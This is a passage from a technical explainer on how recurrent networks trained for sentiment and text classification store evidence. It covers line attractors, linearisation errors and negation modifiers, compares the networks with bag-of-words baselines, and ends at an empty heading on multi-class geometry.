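The simplest of the four designs is the vanilla network, which has fixed weight matrices and a squashing function. The update gate network (UGRNN), the gated recurrent unit (GRU) and the long short-term memory (LSTM) add gates. A gate is a number between 0 and 1, recomputed at every step, that controls how much of an old value the network keeps. The paper trains each design separately on three datasets: 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 film reviews from IMDB, and the 11,855 film-review sentences of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. For each combination of design and dataset, it analyses the network that did best on a validation set. Its main example is the LSTM trained on Yelp, and the measurements below come from that network unless otherwise stated.

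Single hidden units show no obvious pattern of activity over the course of a review, but the units together do. Two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variance in the states visited during 1,000 test reviews, according to principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a cloud of points varies most. The states of an untrained network varied along many more directions on the same reviews. In the trained network, the state started near the middle of this low-dimensional space and moved in small steps towards one of two ends, depending on the sentiment of the review.

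### What counting would look like

The equations for a single integration mode make "counting" precise. Suppose that one mode has an eigenvalue of 1, that all the others decay quickly, and that the Jacobians are the same everywhere along the line. The output at the end of the review is then approximately

$$y \approx y_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta(x_t), \qquad \beta(x) = (w \cdot r_1)\,(\ell_1 \cdot J^{\text{inp}} x),$$

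where $y_0$ is the output before any words arrive. Each word has a fixed score $\beta$, and the network adds up the scores. A bag-of-words classifier has exactly this form. It assigns a weight to every word in the vocabulary and sums the weights of the words in the review, whatever their order. An ideal line attractor of this kind therefore can't classify reviews better than the best possible bag-of-words model. If the input Jacobian changes along the line, a word's score also depends on the total so far, and the equivalence is only approximate.

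Maheswaranathan and colleagues drew four predictions from the hypothesis that the network has a line attractor:

1. The slow points form a one-dimensional curve that runs in the direction of the readout weights.
2. Each of these points attracts nearby states, which then stay almost still until an informative word arrives.
3. Around each point, positive and negative words have effects that can be told apart along some direction.
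4. The recurrent dynamics turn these effects into lasting movement along the curve.

### The shape of the memory and how long it lasts

Maheswaranathan and colleagues searched for slow points with the input set to zero and kept about 500 per network with $q$ below $10^{-8}$. Other cutoffs gave similar results. At the $10^{-8}$ cutoff, a typical unit changes by 0.0001 per step, or 0.0175 over a 175-word review if the drift is steady.

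The points lay along a curve when projected onto the main directions of the hidden states, and the curve's principal direction matched the readout weights. A projection can flatten a more complicated shape, so the analysis also included a search for a curve in the full space using locally linear embedding. This method computes a low-dimensional coordinate from each point's position relative to its neighbours, and the coordinate agreed with the order of the points along the projected curve.

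To test the second prediction, they started the network from randomly chosen states and let it run without input words. The state's rate of change, relative to its size, fell almost to zero within a few steps and was often low from the start. The network is therefore usually close to a slow point while it reads.

Nearly all the modes at these points decayed quickly. The slowest had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens (words or punctuation marks), and the next two had time constants of about 100. By the end of an average Yelp review, the slowest mode therefore retains 84% of the first word's contribution, and the next two each retain 17%. The paper focuses on the slowest mode for simplicity but acknowledges that several probably contribute.

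A near-unit eigenvalue is weak evidence of integration on its own, because every ghost has one. The better evidence for a line is that hundreds of slow points lie in a row and the state settles near them when the words stop.

### Which words get into the count

Maheswaranathan and colleagues defined a word's input projection as the dot product of the word's immediate effect and the selection vector. To compare words, they fitted a separate bag-of-words classifier and used its weights to choose 100 positive, 100 negative and 100 neutral words.

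Positive and negative words pushed the state in opposite directions, and neutral words had much smaller effects. The input projections, averaged over each group of words, had opposite signs for positive and negative words and were close to zero for neutral ones. This held across the slow points, so a word has roughly the same kind of effect whether the review so far has been favourable or hostile, as a running count requires.

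This is the most informative of the four tests because the search for slow points does not force the selection vector to separate positive words from negative ones. However, the test uses the clearest cases, which are words with the strongest or weakest weights in another classifier trained on the same task. Averaging over 100 of them also hides any that behave differently.

For the fourth prediction, the paper compared the right eigenvector $r_1$ with the principal direction of the curve and found that they overlapped far more than random directions would. This is weaker evidence than the test on words, because a curve of fixed points always runs along a right eigenvector, so some alignment is almost guaranteed once the slow points form a nearly straight curve. Random directions are also a weak baseline, since two of them in a high-dimensional space are usually close to perpendicular.

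The other network designs and datasets gave similar results, except that the vanilla network trained on Yelp had an unstable oscillation. Maheswaranathan and colleagues describe the mechanism as nearly universal across the networks they trained, but a peer reviewer pointed out that its details varied, in comments published alongside the paper (NeurIPS, 2019). The separation between positive and negative words differed between networks, and the time constants and the accuracy of the linear approximation differed between points along the same line. The reviewer suggested using this variation. For example, one could check whether evidence accumulates faster at points where the state drifts faster.

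### A good step and a bad review

All four tests describe the trained network's geometry. To see whether the linear equations reproduce its behaviour, Maheswaranathan and colleagues took the true hidden state at each step, found the nearest slow point $h^*$ and predicted the next state with

$$h^{\text{lin}}_{t+1} = h^* + J^{\text{rec}}(h_t - h^*) + J^{\text{inp}}x_t.$$

The linear prediction missed the true next state by about 10% of that state's length. Each prediction started from the true state, so an error at one word did not affect the next. When the linear equations instead continued from their own output, small errors accumulated and the linear trajectory diverged from the real one. Over whole reviews, the linearised network classified much worse than the LSTM.

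The problem also occurs outside text. In *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) linearised networks trained on synthetic memory and integration tasks and had to use one-step predictions instead for the same reason.

Integrators are the hard case for this kind of approximation because they don't forget. Let $e_t$ be the error in the amount stored in one mode, and suppose that each linear step adds a new error $\varepsilon$. The old error decays or persists just as a piece of evidence would:

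$$e_t = \lambda e_{t-1} + \varepsilon, \qquad e_T = \varepsilon\,(1 + \lambda + \dots + \lambda^{T-1}).$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the sum in brackets is $T$, and an error of 0.01 per step adds up to 1.75 after 175 steps. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the sum never reaches 2, so the total error stays below 0.02. The middle column of the table gives the result for other eigenvalues. In the right-hand column, the errors have a typical size of 0.01 but are random and independent, so they partly cancel.

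| λ | Error after 175 steps, same error each time | Typical error after 175 steps, random errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.012 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.023 |
| 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.070 |
| 0.999 | 1.61 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 1.75 | 0.13 |

Errors that always have the same sign do far more damage, and some can be expected because the largest term that a linear approximation leaves out is usually quadratic, and a square has the same sign for positive and negative words. If a word of strength $x$ moves the total by $x + 0.1x^2$, a word of strength 0.3 adds 0.309 and a word of strength −0.3 subtracts 0.291. The two cancel exactly in the linear version, but they leave 0.018 in the real network. In a review with 175 such words, about half of them positive and half negative, the discrepancy grows to about 1.6, which is more than five words would contribute.

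The 10% figure isn't enough to tell how serious this is for the LSTM, for two reasons. First, it measures the error in all directions, but an error persists only to the extent that it projects onto a slow mode's left eigenvector. A large error that enters only the fast modes would soon disappear, while a much smaller one along the selection vector would stay in the count. Second, the figure divides the error by the length of the whole state instead of by the distance moved in that step. If one word typically changes the state by only a few per cent, predicting no change would give a smaller error than the linear equations do. Projecting the one-step error onto the selection vector and checking whether its average is zero would be a better test of the approximation over a whole review.

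The theory has a gap here too. Researchers often justify linearisation by citing the Hartman–Grobman theorem, which states that a nonlinear system near a fixed point behaves qualitatively like its linear approximation. The theorem applies only if no eigenvalue has a magnitude of exactly 1, which excludes a perfect integrator. Smith and colleagues mention this as a potential problem but add that it hasn't seemed to matter much in practice. Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only qualitatively similar behaviour in some neighbourhood of the fixed point, so a linear run may not stay numerically close to the nonlinear one for 175 steps.

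### A linear model trained from scratch

Maheswaranathan and colleagues concluded that the linearised network performs poorly over whole reviews because of errors in the approximation, not because linear equations are too simple for the task. They had trained a linear model directly, without deriving it from the LSTM, and its accuracy came within about 3 percentage points of the LSTM's.

The contrast makes sense given how errors build up. Training adjusts a model according to its answers at the end of the review, so it penalises any bias that accumulates along the way. This corrects both the LSTM and the directly trained linear model. The LSTM's Jacobians miss this correction because they are derivatives at individual points and aren't readjusted after the quadratic terms are dropped.

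The comparison can't establish that the LSTM itself computes linearly, because two models can reach similar accuracy by different means. A linear recurrent model is also close to a bag of words. With a single mode at $\lambda = 1$ it is a bag of words, and with other eigenvalues it can also weight words by their distance from the end. A loss of 3 points from the Yelp LSTM's accuracy leaves about 92%, slightly below the bag-of-words result on the same reviews. The directly trained model therefore shows that adding up word scores is enough for most of the accuracy, which the bag-of-words model had already suggested.

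### Do the networks do better than a bag of words?

If the networks only counted positive and negative words, they would have no advantage over a bag-of-words classifier. The table gives test accuracies from the 2019 paper. Its last column comes from *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, a 2020 follow-up by two of the same researchers.

| Model | Yelp | IMDB | Stanford Sentiment | IMDB, 2020 paper |
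|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.37% | 88.53% | 79.74% | 89.47% |
| Vanilla | 92.96% | 87.08% | 78.09% | 89.55% |
| UGRNN | 95.67% | 87.96% | 77.74% | 89.43% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 86.86% | 80.25% | 89.63% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 86.93% | 80.09% | 91.59% |

On Yelp, the gated networks beat the bag-of-words model by 1.7 to 2.5 points. On IMDB in the 2019 paper, all four networks did worse than the bag-of-words model, and on the Stanford sentences only the GRU and the LSTM beat it, by about half a point or less. Maheswaranathan and colleagues write in their discussion that gated networks did a few points better than the bag-of-words model, which is roughly true for Yelp but not for the other datasets, as the NeurIPS reviewer also noticed.

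The 2019 IMDB networks are therefore good examples of counting in one sense, because they have no extra accuracy for another mechanism to explain, but they are also fairly weak. The LSTM in the 2020 paper scored 4.7 points higher on IMDB and beat its bag-of-words baseline by 2.1 points, while the other three networks stayed within 0.2 points of theirs. The line in the 2019 LSTM was thus found in a network that performed well below what the architecture can achieve on that dataset.

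Shuffling the words of each review measures more directly how much a network relies on counting, since a pure count would stay the same. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* did this with networks trained on ordinary Yelp reviews. The GRU's accuracy fell by about 4 points, to near the level of the bag of words, and the other gated networks lost a similar amount. The vanilla network, which had never beaten the bag of words on Yelp, was insensitive to the shuffling. Word order thus accounts for the gated networks' advantage over the bag of words. Some of that advantage comes from phrases such as "not bad", which the 2019 paper had left unexplained.

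The count also depends on where a word appears. In the GRU, a word's effect on the readout was large at first and took about 50 tokens to settle to its lasting value, so words near the end of a review counted for more. The follow-up removed this emphasis by adding 50 empty tokens to the end of every review, which gave the transients time to decay. Test accuracy fell by only 0.05 points, or 20 reviews, so the emphasis made almost no difference to the classifications.

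### One slow mode or several

In the most detailed independent re-analysis, *A Koopman Approach to Understanding Sequence Neural Models*, Naiman and Azencot (2021) dispute that the memory is one-dimensional. They trained a GRU on IMDB to about 87% test accuracy. They then recorded hidden states from 64 reviews and fitted the single matrix that best maps each state to the next, rather than differentiating the update rule at slow points. Four of the matrix's eigenvalues had magnitudes above 0.99. By the usual formula, the time constants are about 10,000 and 285 tokens for two of them and 172 tokens for the other two, which form a complex pair. Naiman and Azencot concluded that the attracting surface has more than one dimension, with one pair of modes following positive words and the other pair following negative words.

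The two studies disagree less than "one against four" suggests, because both found a few slow modes and Maheswaranathan and colleagues chose to analyse only the slowest. An eigenvalue of 0.99 corresponds to a time constant of about 100 tokens, so the second and third modes in the 2019 LSTM are right at this cutoff.

The fitted modes also need careful interpretation. Naiman and Azencot padded every review to 1,000 tokens, although fewer than 2% of IMDB reviews are longer than 800, so at least a fifth of almost every sequence is padding. Their slow modes therefore partly describe how the hidden state behaves when there is no text to read. The fitted equation also has no constant term, so a mode with an eigenvalue near 1 may represent the average hidden state, which stays the same but stores no evidence.

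Their matrix reproduced more than 99% of the GRU's classifications. As in the 2019 paper, however, it was tested only on predicting one step ahead from the true state. The matrix doesn't receive the next word, but it can still agree with the network because a single word rarely changes the classification of a long review. The relative error in the hidden state was 0.095, but this is a squared quantity, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier 10%. Its square root is 0.31, so the typical error is about 31% of the state's length.

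*Analyzing Populations of Neural Networks via Dynamical Model Embedding* (2023) supports the existence of the line itself, using 20 networks trained on IMDB. It trained a single "meta-model" to imitate all of them, with each network represented by a point in a shared space, and then searched the meta-model for slow points. Line attractors appeared at several places in this space and had very similar shapes within each cluster of networks. This is some evidence that the 2019 result wasn't an accident of a few training runs. However, the lines were found in the meta-model, and using one model to imitate 20 networks could make them look more alike than they are.

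Recent studies generally treat the sentiment result as established and examine how far it extends. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, trained vanilla networks, GRUs and LSTMs to recognise what a user is asking for, a task with more than two classes. The number and type of fixed points depended on the size of the network and the kind of unit, whereas nearly all the sentiment networks had the same arrangement. This suggests that the sentiment networks agree partly because their task needs only one running total.

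*DMDIntel* (2026) fits linear modes to the hidden states of large language models and finds that some persist while others decay before the sentence ends, with marked differences between models given the same text. A mode can persist without counting anything, so the case for counting in the sentiment networks also depends on the finding that positive and negative words enter the slow mode with opposite signs.

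State-space models do not require a search for slow points. They update their hidden state with an explicitly linear rule, and *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) points out that the eigenvalues are parameters of the architecture. When those parameters are fixed after training, an analyst can read the time constants directly from the model. In versions with input-dependent transitions, the rate of forgetting can change from word to word.

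## Negation and emphasis: when one word changes the effect of the next

A running count can't handle phrases such as "not bad", which account for part of the gated networks' advantage over a bag of words on Yelp. The count adds a score for "not" to a score for "bad", but no single score for "not" suits every word that might follow it. In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo linearised the networks at states away from the line attractor to work out how they handle such phrases.

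### Why one linear system cannot negate

In a linear system, the contributions of separate words add. Start the system at a fixed point with output $y_0$, and let $c_k(x) = w \cdot (J^{\text{rec}})^k J^{\text{inp}} x$ be what a word $x$ contributes to the output $k$ steps later. Then

$$y(\text{not good}) = y_0 + c_1(\text{not}) + c_0(\text{good}), \qquad y(\text{not bad}) = y_0 + c_1(\text{not}) + c_0(\text{bad}).$$

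Subtracting one from the other removes "not":

$$y(\text{not good}) - y(\text{not bad}) = c_0(\text{good}) - c_0(\text{bad}) = y(\text{good}) - y(\text{bad}).$$

If "good" is worth +1 and "bad" is worth −1, the right-hand side is +2. A correct reading gives −1 for "not good" and +1 for "not bad", so the difference is −2.

This argument doesn't depend on the number of hidden units or the eigenvalues. It holds even if the matrices change from step to step, as long as the words don't influence the change. Using different matrices at different points along the line attractor doesn't help either. A word's score can then depend on the running total, but the same total can occur with or without a "not" just before the word.

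Negation in real language is more complicated than a change of sign. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition*, collected human ratings of words with and without a negator, on a scale from −1 to 1. "Not" lowered the scores of 45 positive words by 0.959 on average and raised those of 14 negative words by 0.735. These shifts are equivalent to a drop of 0.11 for both groups plus a change of 0.85, downward for positive words and upward for negative ones. A linear system can reproduce the common drop by giving "not" a score of −0.11, but it can't reproduce the change whose direction depends on the word.

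The proof requires a linear readout. Passing the output through a threshold or a sigmoid doesn't change the result, because "not good" would still rank above "not bad". A more general readout could multiply a stored trace of "not" by a stored trace of "good". *Universality of Linear Recurrences Followed by Non-linear Projections* (2023) gives guarantees for models that combine a linear recurrence with a nonlinear function of the hidden state. The sentiment networks have linear readouts, so any multiplication has to happen in the update rule, as the network processes each word.

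### Moving the state before the next word arrives

Two hidden units can negate if the update rule contains a product. Let $s$ be the running total and $m$ a trace of any recent "not":

$$s_t = s_{t-1} + (1 - 2m_{t-1})\,v_t, \qquad m_t = 0.7\,m_{t-1} + n_t.$$

Here $v_t$ is the sentiment of the current word, $n_t$ is 1 for "not" and 0 for any other word, and $s$ is the readout. While $m$ is 0, the network adds each word's sentiment to $s$. The word "not" sets $m$ to 1, which makes the factor in brackets −1, so the network adds the next word's sentiment with its sign reversed. The trace $m$ then shrinks by 30% per word, so the factor gradually returns to 1.

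| Position of "good" after "not" | Trace $m$ when "good" arrives | Change in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1st word | 1 | −1 |
| 2nd | 0.7 | −0.4 |
| 3rd | 0.49 | +0.02 |
| 5th | 0.24 | +0.52 |
| 10th | 0.04 | +0.92 |

The states with $m = 0$ form a line of fixed points, where the recurrent Jacobian has eigenvalues 1 and 0.7. The mode with eigenvalue 0.7 decays within a few steps and has no weight in the readout, so an analyst looking only for lasting evidence would discard it. It matters only because it changes the input Jacobian, and Jacobians computed on the line don't include that change.

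Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found the same arrangement in trained networks. They expanded the update rule around $h^{\text{mod}}$, the state that the network reaches immediately after a modifier word such as "not" or "extremely", and they expanded it only in the input:

$$h_t \approx F(h^{\text{mod}}, 0) + J^{\text{inp}}\big|_{(h^{\text{mod}},\,0)}\; x_t.$$

Only the effect of the next word is linear. The first term uses the full nonlinear update, so $h^{\text{mod}}$ doesn't have to be a slow point.

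The first test used a toy language in which every word's effect was controlled. Ordinary words had sentiments from −2 to +2, an intensifier doubled the sentiment of the next word, and a negator reversed those of the next four. A GRU was trained to output the correct running total at every step of random 50-word reviews. It developed a line attractor, and ordinary sentiment words moved the state along it. The intensifier pushed the state off the line for one step and the negator for four, matching the number of words each was designed to affect. On average, the linear estimate of the next word's effect on the output was 92% of the true effect.

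The recurrent Jacobian at nearby fixed points showed how the state returned to the line. The displacement after the intensifier lined up best with the left eigenvector of a mode that decays very fast, while the displacement after the negator lined up with a pair of oscillating modes. A single decaying mode would weaken the negation from the first step, whereas an oscillation can stay near its peak for a while before dropping, which may be why training produced an oscillation. Removing the fast mode from the state after "extremely" eliminated the extra weight on "bad", and removing the oscillating pair eliminated the effect of "not" on a "bad" several words later.

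### Finding the modifiers in real reviews

Nobody labels the modifiers in Yelp reviews, so Maheswaranathan and Sussillo looked for words that change the input Jacobian. For each of the 10,000 most common words, they started the GRU at a point $h^*$ on the line attractor, fed it the word, and computed

$$\Delta J^{\text{inp}} = J^{\text{inp}}\big|_{(h^{\text{mod}},\,0)} - J^{\text{inp}}\big|_{(h^*,\,0)}, \qquad h^{\text{mod}} = F(h^*, x^{\text{mod}}).$$

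They measured the size of this matrix by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Most words barely changed the Jacobian, but a long tail changed it a lot. They counted every word with a norm above 0.1 as a modifier. The threshold is arbitrary, but they report that the results aren't particularly sensitive to it.

The list includes "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", and also "two", "poisoning" and "worst". Some of these may be false positives, since the norm also counts changes that never reach the readout. All the measurements used the same starting point $h^*$, so they describe how modifiers act at one value of the running total.

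They then applied principal component analysis to the displaced states, after ensuring that the resulting directions would be orthogonal to the line. Two components accounted for 96.2% of the variance, with negators on one side of the plane they span and intensifiers on the other. The displacement decayed with a mean time constant of 2.6 tokens along the first component and 4.3 along the second, with some spread between words. After five tokens, 15% of an average displacement remains along the first component and 31% along the second. After ten, 2% and 10% remain. The paper's statement that modifiers act for "tens of tokens" is therefore high for a typical modifier. Its other figure, a return to the line within 5 to 10 steps, fits these time constants better.

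The top two principal components of the network's ordinary activity do not capture this plane, because a brief displacement after an occasional word contributes very little variance. Suppose the running total is spread evenly between −5 and 5, while a modifier coordinate equals 1 on 5% of the steps and 0 otherwise. The total then has a variance of 8.3 and the modifier coordinate 0.05, or about 0.6% of the two combined, although every negated phrase depends on it. The method found the plane only because it analysed states selected using the change in the Jacobian.

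The same problem affects other kinds of network. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a feedforward network trained to report two features of its input, one a simple linear function and the other highly nonlinear. It classified both perfectly on new examples. But in the last hidden layer, the linear feature explained over 50% of the variance and the nonlinear one only about 5%, and the top principal components showed no clear trace of the nonlinear one. A clean line in a plot of two or three principal components of a sentiment network is therefore no evidence that the line is the whole mechanism.

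To see what a modifier does to particular words, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo computed its "barcode", the change it causes in each following word's immediate effect on the output:

$$\text{barcode}(x) = w \cdot \Delta J^{\text{inp}} x.$$

A word's barcode shows how it changes the effect of the next word, plotted for 100 strongly positive and 100 strongly negative words. The barcode of "the" is close to zero everywhere. "Extremely" makes positive words more positive and negative words more negative, while "not" shifts both groups towards the opposite sentiment.

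The two components of the plane have broadly similar barcodes and differ mainly in speed, but some words affect only one of them. "Stars" has a large value on the fast component and almost none on the slow one, and "zero" and "five" move the state only along the fast component. In "zero stars" and "five stars", the number comes directly before the noun, so a brief effect is enough.

### The input Jacobian as a product of state and word

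A short formula summarises how the input Jacobian changes as the state leaves the line:

$$J^{\text{inp}}\big|_{(h^{\text{mod}},\,0)} \approx J^{\text{inp}}\big|_{(h^*,\,0)} + \sum_{p=1}^{P} \big((h^{\text{mod}} - h^*) \cdot m^p\big)\, A^p.$$

The dot product measures how far the state has moved along a modifier direction $m^p$. The fixed matrix $A^p$ specifies how each word's effect changes per unit of that movement. As the state returns to the line, the dot product shrinks and the modification fades. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo fitted the directions and matrices to the actual Jacobians after the modifier words. One term captured 83% of the variation, two captured 96%, and three captured 98%.

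Multiplying $A^p$ by the next word $x_t$ gives a product of state and word, called a bilinear term because it is linear in either one when the other is held constant. In a Taylor expansion, this is a second-order term arising from the mixed derivatives $\partial^2 F / \partial h\, \partial x$, so linearisation at a fixed point drops it. The same derivatives determine how a word changes the recurrent Jacobian. In the two-unit example, "not" reverses the effect of "good" or, equivalently, "good" creates a connection of strength −2 from the trace $m$ to the total.

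The matrices $A^p$ allow a modifier to affect each word differently, as modifiers do in natural language. In the ratings by Kiritchenko and Mohammad, "good", "easy" and "better" score between 0.49 and 0.60, but "never good" scores −0.54, "never easy" −0.11 and "never better" +0.67. Reversing the sign or shifting every score by a fixed amount doesn't reproduce these differences.

A network can also have bilinear updates built in from the start. In *Revisiting Bi-Linear State Transitions in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ebrahimi and Memisevic (2025) study networks whose next state consists only of products of hidden units and inputs. They prove that such a network can simulate any finite-state machine, a device that moves between a limited number of states according to its input. One of their test tasks is parity, which means determining whether a sequence contains an odd number of 1s. Each 1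 reverses the answer, so parity is repeated negation. A version with random, frozen recurrent weights learned parity perfectly from two examples, with only the readout trained.

Repeated negation is harder for a mechanism that adds displacements. In the two-unit example, "not not good" raises the trace to 1.7, so "good" changes the total by −2.4 instead of +1. The toy language never placed a second "not" within four words of the first, so its results don't cover this case. Ebrahimi and Memisevic found that additive terms made such tasks harder to learn, and removed those terms from their networks.

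Transformers process a whole phrase at once through attention, so they can handle negation another way. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *How Language Models Process Negation* that two language models partly suppress the negated concept but mostly build a new representation of the phrase, so that "not gas" promotes liquids and solids.

### Adding modifiers to a bag of words

If modifiers explain the GRU's advantage, a bag-of-words model with modifiers should recover it. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo added 400 modifier words to such a model, each with its own strength $\alpha_m$ and time constant $\tau_m$. A modifier that occurred $k$ words ago contributes $\alpha_m e^{-k/\tau_m}$ to the current modification $g_t$, and the output is

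$$y = b + \sum_{t} \Big( \beta(x_t) + g_t \sum_{p=1}^{3} \beta^p_{\text{mod}}(x_t) \Big).$$

Here $\beta$ contains the ordinary word scores, and each $\beta^p_{\text{mod}}$ contains separate scores that apply only after a modifier. A simpler version has no separate scores and multiplies the ordinary ones by $1 + g_t$. Other versions also treat the beginning and end of the review as modifiers. The last column gives the share of the GRU's advantage on Yelp that each model recovers.

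| Model | Yelp | IMDB | Share of the GRU's advantage on Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.57% | 89.47% | 0% |
| + beginning and end, separate scores | 94.37% | 89.60% | 35% |
| + modifiers that scale the ordinary scores | 94.76% | 89.90% | 52% |
| + modifiers with separate scores | 95.40% | 90.68% | 81% |
| + modifiers, beginning and end, separate scores | 95.63% | 90.75% | 91% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 89.63% | 100% |

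The third row is perhaps the most striking because it closes half the gap on Yelp with only 800 extra parameters, two for each modifier. Separate scores add another 0.64 points, which fits the human evidence that negation does more than multiply a word's score by a constant.

As printed, though, the formula effectively tests one bilinear term rather than three, because the same factor $g_t$ multiplies all three sets of modifier scores, making them equivalent to a single set containing their sum. The paper's parameter count agrees with this reading. It includes two numbers per modifier, a strength and a time constant, whereas three different terms would require three strengths per modifier. Unless the code differs from the formula, the modifier part of the model has the form of the one-term approximation, which captured 83% of the variation in the GRU's Jacobians.

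The scores also came from training on the reviews, not from the GRU's matrices. The 95.63% therefore shows that modifiers are enough to nearly match the GRU's accuracy on Yelp, but evidence that the GRU uses the same method has to come from its Jacobians and from interventions on it. The comparison doesn't hold on IMDB, where the GRU beat the plain bag of words by only 0.16 points and the full augmented model beat it by 1.28, apparently by using context that the GRU failed to learn.

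### Removing the mechanism from the network

To test whether the GRU needs the modifier subspace, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo projected the hidden state out of it at every step, which sets the state's coordinates in that subspace to zero. For this test they used a three-dimensional subspace instead of a two-dimensional one. With the projection, "This movie is not awesome. I don't like it." followed almost the same course as "This movie is awesome. I like it.", so the network still added up the sentiment of individual words but no longer applied negation. The table compares the projection's effect on the whole Yelp test set with the effects of their other interventions.

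| Intervention | Loss of test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the words of each review | about 4 points |
| Remove the modifier subspace at every step | about the same |
| Remove a random three-dimensional subspace at every step | negligible |
| Remove the modifier subspace from the initial state only | 0.17 points (68 reviews) |
| Add 50 empty tokens at the end | 0.05 points (20 reviews) |

The losses in the first two rows are similar, which suggests that most of what the GRU gains from word order passes through this subspace. But both losses are larger than the GRU's 2.3-point lead over the bag of words. Shuffling leaves the modifiers in the review but makes them act on the wrong words, which could explain the excess in the first row. It can't explain the excess in the second row, which may arise because the GRU learned word scores that are correct only when the modifiers work, or because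 the projection damages something else.

The random control is weak evidence against such damage. The paper numbers one of the GRU's modes 194, so the network has at least that many hidden units. A random three-dimensional subspace therefore contains, on average, less than 2% of the state's squared length. A control that removed as much activity as the modifier subspace contains would be more convincing.

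Zero is also a questionable replacement value. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) argues that zero is arbitrary and can push a network outside its usual range, and recommends an average value or one taken from another input. In the GRU, the natural choice would be the value of those coordinates on the line attractor, which need not be zero. For a language model that tracks line length, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) makes the same comparison with a random subspace, and warns that a subspace may also carry unrelated features. Removing the subspace in that model had a large effect only when the next token was a newline. The corresponding check for sentiment would be whether the projection harms performance only on reviews that contain modifiers.

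The effects at the bottom of the table concern position, which is a real but minor part of what the GRU learned. The GRU's trained initial state lies far from the line attractor and has a barcode similar to that of "extremely", so the opening words of a review count for more. The extra weight on the final words, which the 50 empty tokens remove, comes mostly from two modes with time constants of about 7 and 20 tokens. The two accuracy losses add up to 0.22 points, close to the 0.23 points that the bag-of-words model gains when it receives beginning and end terms on top of its modifiers.

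The LSTM gave results much like the GRU's. The vanilla network had no clear modifier subspace and responded to "not awesome" almost as it did to "awesome". Maheswaranathan and Sussillo suspect that the network was too hard to train, since its squashing function could in principle implement the same mechanism.

### Which parts are linear

Much of this account still uses linear analysis. An integration mode stores the total, and the modifier displacement decays roughly exponentially. A single linear system with a few slowly decaying modes can explain the emphasis on final words. Explaining the emphasis on opening words requires an input Jacobian that changes with position, but the words' contributions still add if that change doesn't depend on the words.

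Negation and intensification break the additivity because the next word's effect depends on the product of its input and a term set by the current state. Once that state is known, the next word acts almost linearly. The jump from the line to $h^{\text{mod}}$ comes from the full update rule, not from a linear approximation.

Leaving out the product may explain part of the linearised LSTM's poor performance in the 2019 study. Equations taken from the nearest slow point give "good" a positive effect even after "not", and this error is added to the running total. The omission can't explain much more than a few points of lost accuracy, however, because a bag-of-words model makes the same mistake and still classifies over 93% of Yelp reviews correctly.

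Whether the modification appears in the input Jacobian depends partly on the choice of variables. *Brief technical note on linearizing recurrent neural networks (RNNs)* (2023) makes this point for networks in which a constant cue sets the context, and the same algebra applies to a vanilla network that reads words. If the hidden state is defined as the output of the squashing function, the input Jacobian is $DB$, and the slopes in $D$ vary with the state. If it is defined as the sums that enter the squashing function, the input Jacobian is the constant matrix $B$, and only the recurrent Jacobian $WD$ depends on the state. Both definitions give the same output for every sentence, but a search for modifiers by changes in the input Jacobian would find them only with the first.

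## Topics, star ratings and emotions: how the task sets the shape of the memory

A network that sorts reviews into favourable and unfavourable needs only one running total. Networks seem to need more when they sort news articles into several topics, predict a shop review's rating from one to five stars, or detect several emotions in a single comment. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, trained GRUs, LSTMs and UGRNNs on all three kinds of task to find out how many totals the networks keep. They found surfaces of slow points instead of a single line, and concluded that the structure of the training data determines the surfaces' shape and number of dimensions.

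### Why N classes call for N − 1 totals

With $N$ classes, the readout has a weight vector $w_i$ and an offset $b_i$ for each class, and it produces $N$ scores, $y_i = w_i \cdot h_T + b_i$. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i}}{e^{y_1} + \dots + e^{y_N}}.$$

Adding the same constant $c$ to every score multiplies the top and the bottom of this fraction by $e^c$, which cancels. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between scores, and $N$ scores have $N - 1$ independent differences.

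Suppose that a document contains five words typical of class 1, three of class 2 and two of class 3, and that each word adds 1 to the score of its class. The scores (5, 3, 2) give probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%, and scores of (105, 103, 102) give the same probabilities. To compute them, a network only needs to store that class 1 leads class 2 by two and class 2 leads class 3 by one. It doesn't need to store that it has read ten informative words.

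To drop the common part without favouring any class, subtract the average score from each score. The counts (5, 3, 2) have an average of 3.33 and become (1.67, −0.33, −1.33). Three numbers that add up to zero lie on a plane through the origin, so the memory is two-dimensional. A single word of class 1 changes the scores by (1, 0, 0), which becomes $(\tfrac{2}{3}, -\tfrac{1}{3}, -\tfrac{1}{3})$ on this plane, and the other two classes give the same numbers in a different order. The cosine of the angle between any two of these steps is

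$$\frac{-\tfrac{2}{9} - \tfrac{2}{9} + \tfrac{1}{9}}{\tfrac{4}{9} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \tfrac{1}{9}} = -\frac{1}{2},$$

so the three steps have equal lengths and point 120 degrees apart. One word of each class brings the state back to where it started. After at most ten words, the state must lie inside a triangle whose corners stand for ten words of a single class.

With four classes, the same argument gives a tetrahedron in three dimensions. Shapes in this family are called simplices, and $N$ classes give one with $N$ corners in $N - 1$ dimensions. For two classes it is a line segment, as in the sentiment networks.

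### The triangle in trained networks

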